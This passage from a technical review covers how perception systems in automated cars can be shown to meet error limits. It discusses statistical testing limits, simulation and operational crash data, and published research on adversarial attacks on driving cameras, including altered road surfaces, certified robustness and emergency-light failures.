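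With this way of counting, the 1% limit requires at least 299 recordings in each condition to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation data contain 24 daylight scenes with rain. Even if the detector made no errors in half of those scenes, those 12 scenes could support a limit no lower than about 22%.

### The older argument about rare failures

Patel and Jung did not have enough data to test whether a limit of 1% was met. Requirements for complete vehicles are far stricter, and three earlier publications calculated how much data would be needed to confirm them by testing alone.

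In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined software that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 114 years. They also checked whether engineers could instead fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, removing the first few faults reduced the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

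Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test says about the future. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing and the engineers know nothing else about it, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million.

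Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

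Standards have not resolved the conflict. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Testing components against weaker limits

In most of the cases so far, engineers respond to this argument by breaking the target down so that each component has a limit loose enough to test. This works only if something else prevents the accident when the component fails. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) converts an hourly limit into a limit per demand, but changing the unit doesn't by itself reduce the driving needed. As with the trains, confirming 10⁻⁷ failures per hour takes 30 million hours of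 normal operation either way. Engineers save time only if they can stage demands faster than they arise in service.

Morikawa and Matsubara also describe a design in which a separate monitor watches for dangerous situations and either stops the network's software or replaces its output with a safe value. The monitor then has to meet the whole safety requirement, so the network doesn't have to meet any of it. This assumes that nothing disables the monitor and the network at once.

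Redundant networks depend on the same assumption, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that it can fail even if separate teams develop the networks, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles in the hardest 1% of scenes and 0.01% in all others. Each misses about 0.11% overall, so if they were independent, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 800,000 cases. But both miss it about once in 10,000, because nearly all their misses fall in the same scenes.

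### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and the Bayesian statistics that Berk and colleagues recommend for car sensors can take this into account. Littlewood and Strigini's formula then becomes

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the prior belief. With a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b hours before the test and b + t₀ hours after it. An engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median of a million must therefore have believed in 999,000 hours from the start. The test contributes a thousandth of the result.

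A good record with earlier products is only a weak basis for the belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still an 8% chance that the next product falls short.

For learned components, Dong and colleagues suggest using their estimate of a classifier's reliability as the prior in a statistical analysis of the whole vehicle. That analysis then depends on the assumptions behind the estimate, including independence between regions of the input space. With conventional software, engineers can also argue that a simple program probably contains no faults. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think this argument can't be made for neural networks,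 because it is too easy to find inputs on which they fail.

Regulators have another reason for caution. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting a very low accident probability often turn out to be wrong. Even a small chance of such an error can raise the expected failure rate far above the claimed rate. Suppose one in 20 such claims is wrong, and the true failure rate in those cases is 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 10⁻⁹. The expected rate for a newly approved system is then 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 500 times the claimed value. Operating experience does help here, because after 500,000 hours without a failure, the probability that the claim is wrong in this way falls from 5% to 0.04%.

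### Simulating rare events

With 10,000 simulators running in parallel in real time, 30 million hours of driving take about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier article and agreed that cheap computing had relaxed the limit on test time. Engineers must now ask whether they can trust the simulator and the program that checks each result. For perception, simulated sensor data must also cause the same errors as real data. The safe.trAIn project could not demonstrate this for its trains.

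Simulation also lets engineers test rare conditions more often than they occur and weight the results afterwards, but whether the detector meets its limit can then depend on the weights. Suppose 0.5% of accepted detections are wrong in clear weather and 5% in rain. If it rains 10% of the time, the average is 0.95% and the detector meets a 1% limit. If it rains 20% of the time, the average is 1.4% and the detector misses the limit. Patel and Jung avoid this dependence by requiring the detector to meet the limit in each kind of weather separately.

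*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a test track where spray nozzles produce artificial rain above a single lane. The researchers place dummies in the spray and compare the LiDAR data with recordings made in real rain of similar intensity. A facility like this could supply many more rain tests than the 24 scenes in nuScenes. But even if the LiDAR data from a dummy look realistic, a detector may not make the same mistakes as on a wet road with traffic and spray from other cars. Repeated runs under the same nozzles would also be similar to each other, like frames from one drive, so a thousand runs would not count as a thousand independent tests.

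### Collecting evidence after release

If testing can't confirm the target before deployment, the remaining evidence has to come from operation. Kalra and Paddock recommended regulations that adapt as experience accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start with a less strict requirement, provided society decides openly whether to accept the risk.

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply roughly 185 crashes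 instead of 1,025, more than enough for a clear result. For deaths, however, 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies and the software stays the same throughout.

Crash counts also get small when engineers look at one place or condition. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Even zero such crashes would be weak evidence of an improvement, since a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none.

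Evidence from operation also requires complete data. A driverless crash rate can't be calculated without driverless mileage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that companies must report their crashes but not how far they drive or whether a human was at the wheel. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

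Crash counts reveal a perception problem only after people have been hurt. Patel and Jung plan to investigate whether software could monitor the detector's uncertainty values during operation and raise an alarm when they change, without anyone labelling the data. Such a monitor should easily pick up the shift between nuScenes and KITTI. Rain would be harder, because it changed the typical uncertainty of correct detections and of wrong ones by at most 0.03 each, so the monitor would have to pick up a change in the proportion of detections that were wrong.

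## Deliberate attacks on driving cameras: error limits from threat scenarios

Crash records and test drives show how often a perception system fails when nobody is attacking it. An attacker who alters a road surface or tampers with a camera can turn a rare error into one that happens every time. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are therefore weak evidence of how its system would handle an attack that nobody attempted during those miles.

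An attacker can also choose when errors happen. Oboril and colleagues' limit on missed vehicles is five times looser than their limit on crashes because most misses are harmless. This allowance no longer applies if an attacker can make every miss happen in a dangerous situation. Redundancy also gives less protection against attacks. The six channels of the driverless freight train would all miss an obstacle about four times in a billion if they failed independently, but an attacker looks for a common cause that makes them all fail. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites physical changes that caused matching errors in camera and LiDAR data.

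Engineers therefore have to decide which attackers the car must withstand instead of starting from an accepted error rate. The limit must then hold for every error those attackers can cause.

### Describing the attacker

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, contains a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes its main steps. For a car that steers by camera, the result might look like this:

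| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Asset (what needs protection) | The lane position that the camera software reports to the steering |
| Damage scenario | The car leaves its lane and hits an oncoming vehicle |
| Impact | Severe |
| Threat scenario | Somebody alters the road surface so that the software reports the lane in the wrong place |
| Attack path | From the road surface through the camera and the lane detector to the steering |
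| Feasibility | Medium |
| Cybersecurity goal | No alteration of the road surface may make the car leave its lane before the driver can take over |

Engineers rate the impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), they derive the safety rating from ISO 26262.

Attack feasibility replaces frequency, but it isn't a probability, so engineers can't use it to calculate an accident rate. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists five factors that determine it: the time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment an attack requires. Together they describe an assumed attacker, for example a specialist who knows the steering software in detail and has access to public roads but not to the car. This attacker can change what the camera sees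 but not the data inside the car, so the error limit has to cover only the first kind of attack.

An attack's risk level depends on its impact and feasibility, and can be as high as 5. An attack with the most serious impact gets level 5 if its feasibility is high, and still level 3 if its feasibility is low.

To get an error limit from the procedure, engineers still have to work out which errors the attacker can cause and how large an error the car can tolerate. The tolerable size depends on whether anyone can correct the error in time. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk* notes that this factor, controllability, is optional in threat analysis. The limit in the following case depends entirely on it.

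### How much drift a driver can correct

Automated lane centring steers a car along the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested whether an altered road surface could make such a car leave its lane. They counted an attack as successful if the car reached the lane line in less than 2.5 seconds, the time they assumed an attentive driver needs to react.

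This definition gives a limit on how fast the car may drift sideways:

drift < clearance / reaction time

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of clearance on each side. With 2.5 seconds to react, the drift must stay below 0.36 metres per second. Sato and colleagues used a Toyota RAV4, which is about 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors and has less room:

| Vehicle and lane | Clearance | Drift limit with 2.5 s to react | Drift limit with 6.2 s to react |
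|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m car, 3.6 m lane | 0.90 m | 0.36 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| RAV4, 3.6 m motorway lane | 0.735 m | 0.29 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| RAV4, 2.7 m local lane | 0.285 m | 0.11 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

The 2.5-second reaction time comes from a Californian drivers' handbook, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 to act. Sato and colleagues chose the shortest of several official figures so as not to overstate the attack's success. That choice makes a safety limit more lenient, because a shorter reaction time permits a faster drift. They also cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. The last column shows the limits for a driver who needs 6.2 seconds to react.

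To become a perception requirement, the drift limit must be converted into an error in the reported lane. Suppose the lane detector reports a straight road as a gentle bend and the car follows it at 108 km/h. The car's sideways drift grows with the square of time and reaches 0.9 metres in 2.5 seconds if the bend has a radius of about 3.1 kilometres. On a straight road, the detector must therefore never report a tighter bend than this for as long as 2.5 seconds. Even this limit is slightly too lenient, because the car is moving sideways at 0.72 metres per second when the driver takes over, and it drifts further before the driver can stop that movement.

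Brief errors matter much less because the car limits how quickly its steering can turn. At 72 km/h, one wrong frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

### What happened in the tests

Sato and colleagues tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in ordinary cars. For 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, they calculated how the altered surface would change the camera images and the car's path. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of the scenarios, taking about 0.9 seconds on average when it did. The car thus typically drifted nearly three times as fast as the limit allows.

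In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in all 360 runs. The team then drove a real Toyota Camry at 45 km/h past cardboard boxes placed just outside the lane. They fed errors recorded in the simulator into the lane detector's output and left the road unaltered. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with these errors and in none of the ten without them.

The Camry's other safety systems did not help. The lane departure warning did not trigger because it relied on the same lane detector as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged.

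The evidence covers only one product, and nobody drove a full-size car over an altered road. A test with printed roads at one-twelfth scale partly fills this gap. In that test, the real camera and software responded as intended under 12 lighting conditions.

Sato and colleagues also tried five general-purpose defences that filter the image before the network processes it. Whenever a filter left normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. They discuss comparing the detected lane with LiDAR data or a detailed map, but cars with lane centring generally had neither in 2020. The comparison could also raise false alarms whenever the car's position on the map was slightly wrong.

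### Why the usual robustness benchmark sets a different limit

Machine-learning researchers usually test robustness by changing every pixel a little. An image x' counts as a permitted variation of x if

|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value i,

where δ might be 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Researchers generally choose a δ so small that people hardly notice the change. That makes it a useful common yardstick for comparing networks, but nobody derives it from an accident or from what an attacker could do.

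*AD²* (2026) distinguishes digital attacks on the image data, physical changes to the surroundings, and interference with the hardware, for instance by sound or electromagnetic signals. The pixel bound of two brightness steps (2/255) fits only a digital attacker, who need not stay within it. A physical attacker changes part of the scene, often by much more. In Sato and colleagues' tests, the altered road surface differed from the original by up to a fifth of the brightness range, about 25 times the bound, although the rest of the image stayed the same.

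Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) similarly argue in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that pixel bounds don't capture the structure of many real effects. They model geometric changes to the image instead.

The attacker's access also determines where engineers should look for the attack. An altered road affects every vulnerable car that passes, so the defence has to detect something odd in the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) considers damage to the camera's optics. This damage stays with one vehicle, so the camera needs to be inspected.

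### What a robustness certificate proves

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) divides defences into empirical and certified ones. Researchers develop and test an empirical defence against particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change within a stated bound, whatever method the attacker uses.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, use a technique called randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to the image many times and takes the network's most frequent answer. Let Pₐ be the probability of this answer and P_b the probability of the most likely unsafe one. No change to the image smaller than

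τ = (v/2) × (Φ⁻¹(Pₐ) − Φ⁻¹(P_b))

can then make the result unsafe. Here v is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

With v = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and probabilities of 90% and 10%, τ is 0.32. In a colour image of 512 × 256 pixels, LaneNet's image size, τ covers a change of an eighth of a brightness step if the attacker alters every pixel equally, or nearly five steps if the attacker alters only a square of 10 × 10 pixels. An altered road surface fills much more of the image than that square and can differ by about 50 steps.

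A certificate also doesn't show that the original answer was right. A network that confidently misses a pedestrian can be certified to keep missing them after any small change to the image. Each certificate covers only one image, and engineers can't know in advance which images the car's camera will capture.

Yang and colleagues object that ordinary certificates treat all errors alike. In their example, a network judges the weather or road surface so the steering can adapt to the available grip. Mistaking sunshine for rain only makes the car more cautious, but mistaking rain for sunshine can be dangerous. They therefore certify that the network's answer stays within a safe set, and they use a steering controller that remains stable for every grip value in the resulting range.

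For networks that estimate grip as a number, the proof needs a known bound on the error in unaltered images. A stronger attack then widens the range of possible grip values, and the car may have to stop.

### From pixels to a safety verdict

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, set out how to carry a bound on the image through to the vehicle:

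1. Assume a limit on the change to each pixel.
2. Calculate every output the network could give within this limit, which bounds the error in the estimated state.
3. Use reachability analysis, as for the taxiing aircraft, to calculate every state the vehicle could then reach.
4. Accept the system if none of these states is forbidden.

They demonstrated the two halves on different systems. For a small network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, a change of 0.01 per pixel could shift the output by up to 0.29, on a scale from about 0 to 1. The other system was an electric motor whose speed and current had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They could prove one controller safe with estimation errors of up to 0.05, but not with errors of 0.1 or more, so an error bound of 0.29 would have been too loose to prove it safe.

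A year later, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, joined the halves for a simulated car that follows another by camera. Their calculation covers every possible image, not just one. The safe gap is 0.5 to 1.9 in the simulator's units:

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error from changing each pixel by up to 2/255 | 0.0568 | Proof |
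| Distance error on unaltered images | 0.0730 | Largest error in the dataset |
| Total | 0.1298 | Sum |
| Tolerable distance error | 0.14 | Safety analysis of the controller |

The total is below the tolerable error, so the car is safe under these assumptions. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving with attacked images, the error never exceeded 0.14 at the 2/255 bound. At 5/255 it sometimes exceeded 0.14, but without consequences. At 10/255, about 17% of the runs became unsafe.

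The calculation can also work backwards from the hazard to a limit on pixel changes. The tolerable error is 0.14, and subtracting the network's ordinary error leaves 0.067 for the attacker. If the error grows in proportion to the pixel change, the car can tolerate a change of about 2.4/255 per pixel. This limit would still not describe an attacker who alters the road.

A value measured on the dataset accounts for more than half of the tolerable error, and an unfamiliar image could exceed that value. The images are also only 24 × 48 pixels, less than 1% of the pixel count of LaneNet's images.

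Recent work still avoids calculating through a full-size vision network. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a model that generates an image from the vehicle's state. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), on robots that handle objects, verifies only the small network that turns the large image-processing network's output into actions.

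### Emergency brakes, drivers and flashing lights

Since proofs don't yet cover real driving cameras, a car has to rely on other safeguards when an attack succeeds. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such safeguards in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, using a simulator and a newer version of OpenPilot. They injected errors as large as those caused by earlier attacks, either in the distance to the vehicle ahead or in the curve of the lane. Without safeguards, every run with injected errors ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 runs without an attack.

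| Safeguard | Accidents prevented: distance errors | Accidents prevented: lane errors |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake that uses the attacked data | 19% | 40% |
| Emergency brake with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 s | 40% | 48% |
| Driver who reacts after 1 s | 53% | 78% |
| Driver (2.5 s), independent brake and limits on control commands | 100% | 53% |

An independent brake can therefore compensate for large distance errors, as long as the assumed attacker can't also falsify its sensor's readings. No safeguard in the table reliably compensates for lane errors, so the lane detector needs a strict error limit. One combination of safeguards prevented 47% of the accidents caused by lane errors on a road with normal grip, but only 18% on a road with a quarter of that grip.

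Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When both kinds of error occurred together, the driver alone prevented 69% of the accidents. Adding the emergency brake and the command limits reduced this to between 50% and 52%, because the brake overrode the driver. The simulated driver follows fixed rules, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what people would do.

Other parts of the vehicle can sometimes compensate when an attack makes a detector fail. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time could have no effect on the complete driving system. A high success rate against a detector therefore does not show that the car exceeds its error limit.

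In a survey of industry practitioners and academic researchers, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) found that the most common defences against jamming and false sensor signals were combining several sensors and detecting anomalies, at 85% each. Only 30% reported training networks on attacked data, and 18.5% used physical protection such as shields.

Some errors that an attacker could cause also happen by accident. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's, to record cars with flashing emergency lights. They ran four publicly available detectors on the recordings because they had no access to the manufacturers' detectors. In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, it repeatedly fell below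 0.4 for at least three of the four detectors. The effect occurred mainly in the dark, and adding a tracker did not solve the problem. The team's defence raised the average confidence of two detectors by 0.20 and was fast enough for use while driving.

Engineers have to treat these lights as a triggering condition, whose frequency they can measure and include in an accident rate. If the assumed attacker can obtain such lights, the car also has to cope with them at the worst possible place and time, however rare they are in normal traffic.

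Feldman and colleagues informed the manufacturers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The regulator replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws.
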